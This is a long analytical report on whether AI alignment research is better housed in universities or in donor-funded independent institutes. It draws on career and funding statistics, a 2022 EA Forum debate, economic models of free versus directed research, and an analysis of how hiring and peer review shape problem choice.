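# University Incentives and Independent Institutes: Who Sets the Agenda in AI Alignment Research

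## The two claims and the two settings

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, pursue what their developers and users intend. It is done in university departments, in nonprofit institutes funded mostly by donations, at the companies that build the systems and in a few government bodies. Researchers disagree about where to house work that may take ten years or more to produce results. One common claim is that universities last, but push researchers toward problems that yield papers and grants. Another is that independent institutes can close when a donor leaves, but are free to choose their own problems.

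The two claims seem to describe a simple trade of freedom for permanence, but whether they do depends on whose freedom is meant and what one hopes will last.

### A subject without a department

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes the alignment problem in the usual way, as getting AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values. Much current work deals with existing machine learning systems. Researchers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), study what happens inside a trained model (interpretability), and test how models behave once people use them. This work fits well in a computer science department. Machine learning conferences publish it, and their reviewers know how to judge it.

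Other parts of the subject have no such home, partly because they need several disciplines at once. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funds alignment research through its Alignment Project, expects progress to draw on fields as far apart as cognitive science and information theory. Its *Our priority research areas* sorts the open questions by discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that a mathematician or an economist can go straight to the familiar part. Someone still has to combine the answers, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, identifies translating ideas between domains as the main barrier to cooperation.

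Alignment researchers also lack a settled set of shared concepts, theories and methods. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki entry from a small research group, describes this as the lack of a scientific paradigm, in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's sense. Dovetail works on agent foundations, which tries to define precisely what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. One problem in this area is an old puzzle from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, about what program would make a computer the size of Jupiter fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. MIRI's answer was that nobody knew how to write it. It is also unclear which university department should work on such problems.

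A publishable problem is one likely to yield a paper that reviewers in an established field will accept, within the time a researcher's career stage allows. A fundable problem is one that a grant panel or donor is likely to pay for. The diamond puzzle is unlikely to yield such a paper, and whether it is fundable depends on the funder.

### The university career

In the United States, an academic career begins with a doctorate, which usually takes five or six years under a supervising professor. In 2024, 58 percent of new doctoral graduates in computing had been supported mainly by research assistantships or traineeships. A research assistantship is typically paid from the supervisor's grant, so the student works on a topic the grant covers. In mathematics and statistics, 63 percent had been supported mainly by teaching assistantships. These students are paid to teach, so they probably have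 more say over their thesis.

The next stage is the postdoc, a temporary research job of perhaps two or three years. US institutions had 1,042 postdocs in computer and information sciences in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Primary source of support for postdoctoral appointees in science, engineering, and health*. The federal government was the main supporter of 39.4 percent of them, the host institution of 35.1 percent, and other domestic sources of 15.5 percent. The center's *Primary mechanism of support for postdoctoral appointees in science, engineering, and health* reports that research grants supported 68.2 percent of computing postdocs in 2023. Fellowships, which more often let the postdoc choose the topic, supported only 8.3 percent.

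A few postdocs then win a place on the tenure track, a fixed probationary period as a professor, usually about six years, that ends in either a permanent post or departure. The university pays most of the professor's salary, but the professor has to raise grants for nearly everything else, including students, postdocs and computing time. At the end, a committee reviews the professor's papers and grants and asks outside experts to assess them. Choosing a problem that might take ten years is therefore risky, because the committee decides after about six.

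Tenure removes the deadline, and the university keeps paying the professor's salary. Barring misconduct or a financial emergency, it can rarely dismiss the professor for working on something unfashionable. But this freedom mainly covers the professor's own time, because students still need papers to get jobs and their stipends still come from grants. Someone who starts a doctorate at 23 may be in their late thirties before gaining even this much independence.

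### The independent institute

An independent institute is a nonprofit research body outside any university, company or government, usually funded by donations. It has no owners, but a board is legally responsible for it and can appoint and dismiss the director. The director draws up the research plan, hires the staff and spends much of the year raising money. Staff researchers are employees and have no equivalent of tenure. Donors give either unrestricted grants, which the institute may spend on any of its work, or money tied to a project or condition.

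A group's name often doesn't show which setting it belongs to. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected papers from a list of 35 AI safety labs that includes the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which is part of the University of California, Berkeley. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are on the same list. This argument tends to leave out a third setting, companies, although *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than leading American universities. Companies are also the well-paid alternative for researchers in the other two settings.

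Institutes depend on a small number of donors. US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, an online publication about AI, so most organizations in the field turn to philanthropists who worry about advanced AI. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which is also Transformer's main funder. Between January 2024 and late 2025, Coefficient Giving put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI, including some at universities.

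### Who decides, and what lasts

Agenda control is the power to decide which problems people work on, and to drop or withhold work. Three different people may hold this power, though participants in the debate tend to attribute it to the institution.

Control over what is studied may rest with the individual researcher, as it does when tenured professors decide how to use their own time, or with an institute's director. If the director holds it, a junior researcher can have less choice than a doctoral student with a fellowship, even at an institute entirely free of grant panels and journal editors. A funder may also hold control in either setting. In the first round of the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Its staff then worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets before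 expert reviewers assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding. The funder therefore influenced the design of the funded projects as well as their number.

Withholding belongs in the definition because it affects which problems researchers choose. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of papers and blog posts affected which projects people would take on. Few researchers want to work for months on something they expect never to publish. This example comes from a company, but a director or funder with a veto over publication could have the same effect.

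"Universities last" also conflates the durability of jobs, organizations and lines of research. A tenured job often lasts thirty years. Oxford has lasted for centuries, though its Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. Durability here means the chance that a line of research continues over many years, and a line of research can outlast both the job and the organization. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, began as a project inside the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and continued after leaving it. A line of research can also end while the job continues, as when a tenured professor drops a topic.

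### An exchange from 2022

A discussion that began on March 28, 2022 on the EA Forum contains short versions of the arguments for both settings. The forum is the message board of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and whose donors pay for much of AI safety. In *The role of academia in AI Safety*, PabloAMC (2022) argued that the field had relied too long on places like MIRI and on independent researchers, who live on grants and belong to no institute. He conceded that universities are slow, bureaucratic and obsessed with credentials, but he thought peer review forces people to offer "concrete solutions for concrete problems". He argued that to publish, researchers have to break a vague worry into well-defined subproblems. Experienced machine learning researchers, who stay away while the subject is vague, can then work on these subproblems and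 train students to do the same.

He had a personal stake in the matter. Twelve days later, in *A tough career decision*, PabloAMC (2022) explained that he was about to finish a doctorate in quantum algorithms and had found an academic willing to host him for a postdoc in AI safety, provided he could work more or less independently. He would be largely free to choose his problems, but the funding had to come from elsewhere, so he had applied to three funders. One said yes, one said no, and the third was running late. He was leaning toward a job at a quantum computing startup, partly for personal reasons.

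Simon Skade objected to the original post on the day it appeared. He wrote that because academics must publish, they "focus on what you can do with current ML systems" and neglect longer-term, less certain work. He said they also "goodhart" on subproblems that don't take long to solve, meaning they pursue what earns credit until it no longer tracks what matters. He also considered universities too slow, since he could imagine them solving alignment in a hundred years but thought the world had ten.

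PabloAMC called this a bit exaggerated. He replied that some goodharting would be an improvement for a field that could barely measure its progress. He also thought deep learning, the method behind current systems, was the only visible route to much more capable AI, so studying current systems was hardly a distraction. Skade expected future systems to be quite different, though he later accepted that some principles would carry over.

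Skade's first charge therefore depends on a forecast that future AI systems will not resemble today's. If they do, an incentive to study current systems does limited harm. The charge about quick subproblems assumes instead that the important problems are hard to break into smaller ones. Lukas Gloor, another commenter, addressed this assumption most directly. He agreed that turning alignment into concrete problems for academics would be immensely valuable, but suspected that anyone able to do it might already have done the hardest part.

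Steven Byrnes, who attached a note about his own conflict of interest, declined to say in general whether academia suits alignment research. He wrote that some projects on his wish list were clearly suited to it and others "equally clearly a terrible fit". He said the answer also depends on the person, since a professor already in post is well placed to work in academia and someone without credentials is not. In May 2022, he announced the finished set of posts, which ends with the list, in *"Intro to brain-like-AGI safety" series* (Byrnes, 2022). The list separates problems that look like normal neuroscience or normal computer science from those that involve talking openly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. He suggested that readers whose tenure committee finds AGI safety silly might want to avoid the last group.

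Byrnes also doubted that giving money to a university would produce the research the donor wanted. If someone endowed a professorship in AGI safety, he expected the university to take the money and let its professors carry on as before, adding "AGI safety" to their CVs. He saw funding a particular professor's project differently, since a donor could judge it on its merits. He proposed deciding case by case where to base projects, and PabloAMC agreed.

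Byrnes and Jaime Sevilla left one factual dispute open: whether academics are better at solving a problem once somebody has defined it. Sevilla had suggested that they are. Byrnes pointed to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. He said the problem had been well defined for at least two years, and that a disproportionate share of the progress had come from Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. Sevilla answered that universities had produced most of the important advances in interpretability more broadly, such as SHAP and LIME, two methods for explaining a model's individual predictions. Both examples are fair, but a handful of famous cases can't show which setting does better on average, and nobody in the thread offered broader evidence.

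Academic attitudes to alignment have also changed since the discussion. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer. By late 2025, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, was describing AI safety as a "super, super hot topic" among students. The participants barely discussed whether institutes can survive. PabloAMC said he didn't think money was the issue, so support for the fear that an institute may close if its donor loses interest has to come from elsewhere.

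### What each claim would have to show

The first claim needs evidence of lines of alignment research that continued in universities for many years, despite graduations, retirements and expired grants. The age of Berkeley or Oxford is weak evidence for it. The claim about incentives is causal, and a count of topics can't settle it, because people who like short empirical projects may simply prefer universities. Better evidence would follow the same researchers before and after tenure or a change in who pays them. University research would also have to differ from research in other settings. The essay *The Field of AI Alignment* compares the large majority of AI safety researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. If this also describes researchers at institutes and companies, tenure committees can't be the whole explanation.

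The second claim should specify who at an institute chooses the problems. A director may choose them while none of the staff do, and even the director may not be choosing if next year's plan is a guess at what one large donor will renew. The best evidence of independent choice would be problems that an institute took up and kept when neither a grant panel nor its main donor had asked for them. To support the part about vanishing, the claim needs cases where the research itself stopped. A closed office is weak evidence of this, since the researchers may have continued the work elsewhere. Such cases must also be more common than the university equivalent, in which a grant runs out, the postdocs leave and the professor moves on to another topic. Coefficient Giving funds work in both settings, so its departure from the field would hurt some university groups as well.

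## Models of freedom, direction and survival

Economists have built formal models of free and directed research, mostly with drug development in mind. These models can show the conditions under which an argument about universities and institutes holds, but not which setting does better in practice. Some of the arguments hold only under strict conditions.

### Why freedom might suit early work

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, wanted to explain why early research might belong in universities even if companies could patent every idea. They set aside the usual argument for public funding, that companies underinvest in ideas they can't own, and looked only at who controls the research agenda. In their model, individual academics have control that nobody can take back, while in the private sector a director has control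 and uses it.

These definitions do not match the divisions between settings in the alignment debate. An independent institute whose director assigns the problems counts as directed, even though it is a nonprofit.

In the model, a line of research has k stages. It is worth V if every stage succeeds and nothing otherwise. At each stage a researcher can take the practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative, which she may enjoy more but which can't move the line forward. Neither she nor her employer knows in advance which she will prefer, but the probability that she prefers the practical approach is α.

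The researcher could earn R in another profession, and she will do research for R if she can follow her preference. Working against it is as bad for her as losing z in pay. A director always orders the practical approach, which goes against her preference with probability 1 − α, so she asks a director for R + (1 − α)z.

Suppose one researcher is working on the last stage. The expected payoffs, after wages, are:

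- Freedom: αpV − R
- Direction: pV − R − (1 − α)z

Subtracting the first from the second gives (1 − α)(pV − z), so direction is better when the expected prize, pV, is greater than z, the researcher's dislike of doing the wrong kind of work. This condition doesn't depend on α because a researcher who often wanders off gains more from direction but also charges more for it, and the two effects cancel.

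At earlier stages, success only leads to the next stage. The value of reaching that stage is W, after allowing for the wages still to be paid and the chance of failing later. Direction is then the better choice when pW is greater than z. W gets smaller with each step back from the end, while z stays the same, so at some point freedom becomes the better choice.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose V = 20, p = α = 0.5, z = 2 and R = 0, so that a free researcher costs nothing and a directed one costs 1. At the last stage, direction is worth 9 and freedom 5. One stage earlier, direction is worth 3.5 and freedom 2.25. Two stages before the end, freedom is worth slightly more, at 0.875 against 0.75. Three stages before the end, direction would lose 0.56, while freedom is still worth 0.22. A fully directed laboratory would therefore never start this four-stage line of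 research, although the last two stages are best done under direction.

Aghion and colleagues prove that if direction is best at one stage, it is best at every later stage, even when the probability of success varies between stages.

Their own numerical example has eight stages and lets several researchers try the same stage independently. Each researcher who takes the practical approach has a 10 percent chance of success. The final prize V is 100, α is 0.5, z is 1 and R is zero, so academics again cost nothing and directed researchers cost 0.5 each. The best plan leaves the first three stages free and directs the last five, for an expected payoff of 2.08. If a company takes over after the first stage instead, the expected payoff is 0.06.

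The early handover does so badly because of the second stage. A company finds it worth hiring only about two researchers for that stage, which gives a 20 percent chance of success. Free academics can work on it in unlimited numbers, so with academics it succeeds whenever they like the practical approach, which is half the time.

The large proportional gap between 2.08 and 0.06 comes mostly from subtracting wages. The chance of completing all eight stages is 7.8 percent under the best plan and 4.4 percent under the early handover, less than a twofold difference. With a prize of 100, the expected prizes are 7.8 and 4.4. Wages offset about 5.7 of the first and nearly all of the second.

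The example also compares two dates for a handover, not universities with companies. On the same assumptions, relying on either universities or companies alone does much worse than a handover at the right time. Leaving all eight stages to academics would give an expected payoff of 0.5⁸ × 100, or 0.39. A line of research that had to start in a company would be worth nothing, because the company wouldn't hire anyone for the first stage.

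### What freedom costs

The argument so far depends on researchers accepting lower pay in return for freedom. The main evidence that Aghion and colleagues cite is a 2004 study by the economist Scott Stern of recent biology PhDs who had received several job offers. Jobs that gave some freedom to pursue one's own research, or that encouraged publication, paid roughly 20 to 30 percent less. Stern compared offers made to the same person, so differences in ability couldn't explain the gap. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein report in an earlier version of the model, *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (2005), that the finding also held among offers from private companies alone.

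A gap of that size is substantial, but it may be too small to support the argument. Suppose a free researcher costs R per year and spends a fraction α of the time on needed work, while a directed researcher costs 25 percent more and spends all of it on needed work. A year of needed work then costs R/α from the free researcher and 1.25R from the directed one, so the free researcher is cheaper only if α is above 0.8.

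The general form of this condition is that αz must exceed R. If it fails, freedom beats direction only at stages where both would lose money. The eight-stage example meets the condition automatically because it sets R at zero. For the condition to hold with Stern's wage gap and ordinary salaries, academics would have to choose the needed problem about four times in five without being told to, and critics of universities say that they don't.

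Aghion and colleagues give reasons to think the pay gap understates the value of freedom. Stern could observe only people willing to consider both kinds of job, so the data exclude anyone who would refuse direction at any salary. A university may be the only place that can employ such people. The basic model also leaves out the cost of paying the directors.

Later surveys also suggest that researchers differ a lot in this respect. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists how much pay they would need to accept industrial jobs with different opportunities to publish. Some cared little about publishing, and a few seemed to regard it as a burden. More able scientists wanted more money to give up publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed over 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering and found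 some who were unwilling to give it up.

Both surveys measured how much people value publishing, which is different from how much they value choosing their own research problems. Someone who wants to spend ten years on agent foundations might gladly give up publishing to do it. A single average value of z could be badly wrong for such people.

### When wandering is useful

In the basic model, the alternative approach has no value. Aghion and colleagues later relax this assumption by giving the approach some chance of starting new lines of research. The gain from directing researchers must then exceed z plus the expected value of those new lines, so it is optimal to leave researchers free for longer. A company gains nothing from new lines that are too far from a product to cover its wages, so it keeps everyone on the original line.

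In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Murray, Aghion and colleagues tested a related prediction. In the late 1990s, agreements involving the US National Institutes of Health loosened the restrictions on academics' use of certain genetically engineered mice. The researchers compared later work using these mice with work using mice that the agreements didn't cover. Greater openness led to more follow-on research, brought new researchers into the area and widened the range of research paths. The creation of new engineered mice didn't fall.

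This is good evidence that access to other people's results encourages exploration. It is weaker evidence about who should choose the problems. The study compared academics with other academics, and the agreements changed what they could use without changing who directed them.

The 2005 version of the model contains another argument for early freedom, which holds even if free and directed researchers cost the same. Suppose the researcher knows whether a conventional or an unfamiliar approach is right, but the director doesn't. The director understands the conventional approach well enough to interfere with it. Interference improves the odds of success when that approach is right, but it makes the work unpleasant.

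A directed researcher who is allowed to choose will therefore always pick the unfamiliar approach to be left alone. The director learns nothing from her choice, so the director does better to impose the conventional approach every time. A free researcher has no reason to hide what she knows, so she picks the right approach, and a director who takes over at the next stage can learn from her choice.

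Aghion and colleagues work this out for a line with two stages. Take some invented numbers again. The conventional approach is right with probability 0.6. The right approach succeeds half the time, or 60 percent of the time if it is the conventional one and a director interferes. The wrong approach succeeds 20 percent of the time. The chances of completing both stages are then:

- Directed throughout: 0.6 × 0.6² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 23.2 percent
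- Free throughout: 0.5² = 25 percent
- Free first, then directed: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5² = 28 percent

In the model, the advantage of early freedom grows as the director becomes less sure which approach is right. Alignment research seems to involve this kind of uncertainty, since PabloAMC and Skade disagreed about the value of studying current systems. But the model also assumes that the researcher knows which approach works and prefers it. If researchers are guessing too, or prefer whatever a journal will accept, a director learns much less from watching them.

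### Incentives and partial control

Academics in the basic model follow their interests for a fixed wage, with no tenure committee to satisfy and no grants to win. The model therefore leaves out the incentives that critics of universities complain about. A critic could accept all the equations so far and still argue that assistant professors do not have the freedom they assume.

Aghion and colleagues add incentives in a later section, where a researcher's dislike of going against her preference is mild with probability ω and strong otherwise. A small bonus for taking the practical approach, just enough to offset a mild dislike, raises the share of researchers who take it from α to α + (1 − α)ω. If α is 0.5 and ω is 0.4, the share rises from 50 to 70 percent. Researchers with a strong preference for something else don't change their approach.

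In this model, a bonus large enough to sway every researcher costs at least as much as hiring researchers and telling them what to do, so offering one makes no sense. Aghion and colleagues conclude that weak incentives can improve early academic research, but that strong ones are a poor substitute for direction.

They also admit that they modeled the best possible case for academic incentives. Their bonus goes directly to whoever picks the approach that moves the line forward, whereas real rewards depend on things like citations. In their closing remarks, they ask whether such rewards focus researchers on the right projects or just create fads.

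Critics of alignment research in universities complain that the bonus rewards the wrong choice. If so, researchers who would have taken the practical approach, but don't mind much either way, switch to the alternative. The share doing the needed work then falls from α to α(1 − ω), or from 50 to 30 percent with the same numbers. So PabloAMC and Skade disagreed partly about whether the bonus draws researchers toward the real problem or away from it.

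Direction also comes in degrees. Aghion and colleagues note that some employees at 3M and Google could spend a day a week on their own research. Their model therefore assumes that directors must spend effort learning about a project before they can overrule the researcher. This effort becomes more worthwhile as the payoff gets nearer, so directors interfere more in the later stages and researchers ask for higher pay to accept this.

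A company can promise to leave researchers alone, but once it has agreed their pay, its director has a strong reason to monitor their work closely. Aghion and colleagues suggest that universities can keep such a promise because a dean's pay doesn't depend on the results, so a dean won't bother to learn enough to interfere.

This is less certain to work at an independent institute. The director doesn't earn a share of any profits either, but may have taken the job out of concern about advanced AI and care a great deal about the results. That would give the director a strong reason to learn what the staff are doing and overrule them. Staff without tenure have little protection against this beyond the director's word.

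### Rewarding the part that can be counted

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models the problem of a badly aimed reward. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and preferred a fixed salary.

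Holmstrom and Milgrom show when opponents of incentive pay are right. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder for a renovation and can measure whether the work is finished on time but not whether it is done with care. The builder finds an hour spent on speed as hard as an hour spent on care. Any bonus for speed will then lead the builder to put all their effort into speed. If a job done without care is worthless, the owner is better off paying a fixed sum, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

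The result also assumes that the builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and to divide it as the owner asks. Otherwise, a fixed payment might buy very little.

In a simplified model, a researcher spends a fraction x of her time on publishable work and the rest on other work that she thinks matters. Publishable work brings her a reward of a√x, where a stands for everything that depends on papers, including tenure, grants and future jobs. The other work brings v√(1 − x), where v stands for her own interest and conviction. The square roots mean that each extra hour on either kind of work adds less than the one before.

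She does best where the last hour on each kind brings the same reward:

a / (2√x) = v / (2√(1 − x))

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives:

x = a² / (a² + v²)

If a is 2 and v is 1, she spends 80 percent of her time on publishable work. If tenure cuts a to 1, the figure falls to 50 percent. It stays above zero because even a tenured professor and her students benefit from papers.

This is the hopeful account of tenure, and whether professors change direction afterward is an empirical question. The formula also allows a less hopeful outcome, because only the ratio of a to v matters. If six years of writing publishable papers have halved her interest in anything else, v is 0.5 by the time a falls to 1. She is no longer under pressure to publish, but she still spends 80 percent of her time on publishable work.

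An earlier model of Holmstrom's explains why the pressure is worst for the young. *Popular information* (Ellingsen, Persson and Persson, 2016), a background note on that year's economics prize, describes it as a model of career concerns. Because current performance affects future pay, people early in their careers may work excessively hard to impress, while older people with less to prove tend to slack off. In the formula, a is largest for doctoral students and postdocs, who are also deciding what to specialize in.

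The same reasoning applies to institutes as well as universities. If an institute's main donor decides whether to renew funding by counting reports or media coverage, the director faces a large *a* and will probably pass it on to the staff. An institute avoids this problem only if a funder is willing to pay for work that is hard to count.

Rewarding papers can also help. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that if doing more of the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, the best reward for the measured task goes up. PabloAMC's view that peer review makes vague worries solvable fits this case. The simplified formula excludes this case by assuming that the two kinds of work compete for the same hours. Which assumption is closer to the truth probably depends on the problem, and may differ between interpretability and the diamond puzzle.

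Holmstrom and Milgrom propose separating the jobs. An employer who can divide tasks freely between two people should give one all the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and the other all the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak rewards. For alignment research, this might mean paying a few people a steady salary to work on conceptual questions while others compete to publish experiments. The remedy works less well when the same person has to do both kinds of work, as a professor with doctoral students usually does.

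In their model, however, a steady salary can come with little freedom. They expect employers to place more restrictions on people whose main work is hard to measure, because forbidding other activities is the most efficient way to keep attention on the job. Tenure combines a steady salary with very few instructions, whereas the arrangement they recommend looks more like a salaried post at an institute, under a director who knows what needs doing and doesn't count papers.

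### Three successes in a row

Neither of these models includes the possibility that an organization closes. The following illustration, created for this report with invented numbers, shows how the risk of closure trades off against the risk of working on the wrong problem.

A research program needs three successes in sequence, at most one per year. An institute always works on the needed problem. Each year it survives with probability 0.9, and if it survives, it succeeds with probability 0.3. A university never closes and has the same 0.3 chance of success when its researchers work on the needed problem, but they work on it only a quarter of the time. Its chance of success in any year is therefore 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075.

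For the university, the chance of finishing within n years is one minus the chance of having no successes, one success or two. Writing q for the yearly chance of success, this is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ − ½n(n − 1)q²(1 − q)ⁿ⁻²

With q at 0.075 and n at 10, it comes to 1 − 0.4586 − 0.3718 − 0.1357, or about 3 percent.

For the institute, each year ends in one of three ways. It closes (probability 0.1), it survives and succeeds (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27), or it survives without a success (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63). To finish in exactly year n, it needs a success in that year and two others somewhere in the n − 1 years before. The probability of this is:

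½(n − 1)(n − 2) × 0.27³ × 0.63ⁿ⁻³

Adding up the results for years 3 to 10 gives a chance of about 30 percent. With unlimited time, the chance that the next success comes before closure is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.1), or 0.73. The institute needs three successes before it closes, so its overall chance is at most 0.73³, or about 39 percent.

The table gives these results along with some variations.

| Chance of finishing within | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
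|---|---|---|---|
| Institute that may close | 30% | 39% | 39% |
| University, needed problem a quarter of the time | 3% | 39% | 98% |
| University, needed problem always | 62% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Institute, with a successor after each closure | 53% | 99% | over 99% |
| University, one-in-four chance of ever taking the problem up | 15% | 25% | 25% |

With the original numbers, the institute is about nine times as likely as the university to finish within ten years. The university catches up around year 30 and is far ahead after a century. Two people could therefore accept the same numbers but support different settings if one thinks the work has to be done within ten years and the other is planning for a hundred.

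The third row assumes that academics always choose the needed problem. The university then does better than the institute at every horizon, with a 62 percent chance of finishing within ten years, so its poor results in the second row are due entirely to problem choice. To match the institute over ten years, academics would have to choose the needed problem about 65 percent of the time.

The most important omission from the original calculation is that other groups can build on an institute's published work after it closes. The calculation treats closure as wiping out every earlier success. The fourth row instead assumes that a similar institute takes over in the year after each closure, starting from the successes already achieved. This raises the chance of finishing within ten years to 53 percent and removes the 39 percent ceiling. The assumption is optimistic, because some know-how never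 gets into papers, institutes sometimes withhold results, and a successor has to find a donor who wants the same problem solved.

The model also favors the university too much by assuming that its line of research, like the university itself, never ends. If the line ended with probability 0.05 each year, half the institute's risk of closure, and nobody resumed the work, the university's chance of ever finishing would drop to 20 percent, below the institute's 39 percent. The university's 98 percent chance of finishing within a century depends on this assumption.

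It also depends on academics choosing anew each year, because a one-in-four chance will come up often over enough years. But if hiring and peer review keep steering people away from a problem, this year's choice will probably look like last year's. The last row shows the extreme case, in which academics have a one-in-four chance of taking up the problem and staying with it, and otherwise never work on it. The university reaches 15 percent over ten years, which is better than in the original version, but it can't exceed 25 percent even in a century.

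Finally, the institute's director in this model always picks the problem that needs solving. If the director picks it only half the time, the institute's chance of ever finishing falls from 39 to 19 percent.

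## How hiring, tenure and peer review select problems

In the last illustration, the university did badly over ten years only because its researchers worked on the needed problem a quarter of the time. That fraction was arbitrary. In a real department, it depends on many separate decisions by admissions committees, supervisors, reviewers and tenure committees, most of whom have no particular opinion about alignment research.

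A hypothetical student can show where hiring, tenure and peer review decisions matter. She has a mathematics degree and wants to know how closely an AI system's goals must match people's own before it is safe to let the system pursue them as hard as it can. A good answer would be a theorem that also covers systems nobody has built yet. She might need four years to find such a theorem, and it may not exist.

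### Admission and the first papers

Her question fits computer science better than mathematics, so she applies to change discipline. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), a study of doctoral admissions, found that applicants who do this are at a disadvantage, even though they have no reputation to lose yet. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage, so a mathematician who knows no computer scientists has worse odds of admission. Admissions committees may have some reason for caution, since students who changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

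A PhD student who wants to answer a question about all AI systems has about five years to publish the papers she will need to win a postdoc. Her supervisor might suggest starting with something smaller, such as training a few current language models on an imperfect measure of what people want and recording how their behavior changes during training. She could finish in months and would have something to report whatever happened. The advice is sensible and the experiment is worth doing, but it would only answer her question for a few existing systems.

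Conference deadlines also push researchers toward experiments rather than proofs. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, each of which typically accepts submissions once a year. A researcher who is running late can shrink an experiment by testing fewer models, but if her proof is missing a step, she can do little but wait for the next deadline.

Deadlines also affect who reviews her work. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading machine learning conferences, received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews for its 2026 meeting, according to figures cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026). That is almost four reviews per paper, with all the papers arriving at once. In October 2026, the editors of the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), whose papers are presented at an annual conference,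 dropped their single yearly deadline. They explained that assigning all the reviewers at once had led them to choose people by availability, not necessarily expertise.

Conference peer review works better for experiments on language models, which thousands of people can judge, than for new theorems about the goals of hypothetical agents. Far fewer people can check such a theorem, and a conference may have none of them available when it needs reviewers.

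### What reviewers can check

A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a standard way of scoring them. A reviewer with several papers to read can assess a new benchmark fairly quickly by checking whether the tasks make sense and whether the authors tested enough models. Experiments on current models are similarly quick to assess. Other researchers can reuse both soon after publication, so they also tend to attract citations.

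Conceptual arguments are harder to publish than experimental results. If a student argues that a common definition of "goal" fails for systems that can modify themselves, reviewers can't check the claim by rerunning an experiment. A reviewer who doesn't know the alignment literature may not see why the question matters. Long theory papers are also at a disadvantage because longer proofs take more work to check, and most reviewers are unpaid.

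Negative results fare badly too. Suppose the student spends two years on her theorem and learns that the most natural way of stating it can't work. Knowing this would save other people two years, but a reviewer may well ask what the paper has contributed.

A researcher who finds a way around a safety measure may decide that publishing it would help people who intend harm, so the work never reaches a reviewer. An institute's director can read the unpublished work and keep paying the researcher, but a tenure case depends on letters from outside experts, who can't assess work they haven't seen.

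The founders of the new peer-reviewed Alignment Journal gave a similar account of existing venues in April 2026. In their view, machine learning conferences overemphasize short-term gains in what models can do, while traditional journals are slow and their reviewers often don't know the problems that motivate alignment research. Workshops accept more of this work, but a workshop paper doesn't count as a formal publication when its author applies for jobs. The founders had reason to stress these failings because they were making the case for a new venue.

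Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, cite evidence that journal reviewers tend to favor novel manuscripts, and that editors favor them even among papers with the same review scores. Grant panels seem to disfavor novel proposals. Bao and colleagues also cite evidence that reviewers care more about how a paper connects to earlier literature than about its substance. This may hinder conceptual alignment work more than any aversion to novelty does, because much of the earlier discussion took place on internet forums, and an author has few published papers to connect with.

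### Moving away from earlier work

By the end of her doctorate, the imaginary student has three good papers on how language models exploit imperfect rewards, so hiring committees see her as a specialist in that subject. If she returns to her theorem as a postdoc, she moves away from the work that got her the job.

Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, studied millions of papers to measure how moving to a new research area affects citations. They compared the journals each paper cited with those its author had cited in earlier work. A paper that cited the same journals in the same proportions counted as no pivot, and one that cited entirely different journals counted as the largest possible pivot. Papers with the smallest pivots were among the most cited 5 percent in their field 7.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for papers with the largest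 pivots.

*Become a better you* (2021) seems to contradict this. It found that the more scientists had changed direction, the more their average citations had risen compared with their own earlier papers. But scientists whose early papers attracted few citations have more reason to change direction and more room to improve, so this pattern could appear even if changing direction did no good. For someone like the student, whose early papers have done well, the pivot penalty is probably the better guide.

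Scientists may lose less by changing direction when their whole field is changing too. Bao and colleagues studied one such period by tracing 20 years in the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at leading machine learning venues in the decade before 2012. That year, a neural network called AlexNet achieved a breakthrough on a standard image recognition test, and deep learning soon displaced older statistical methods.

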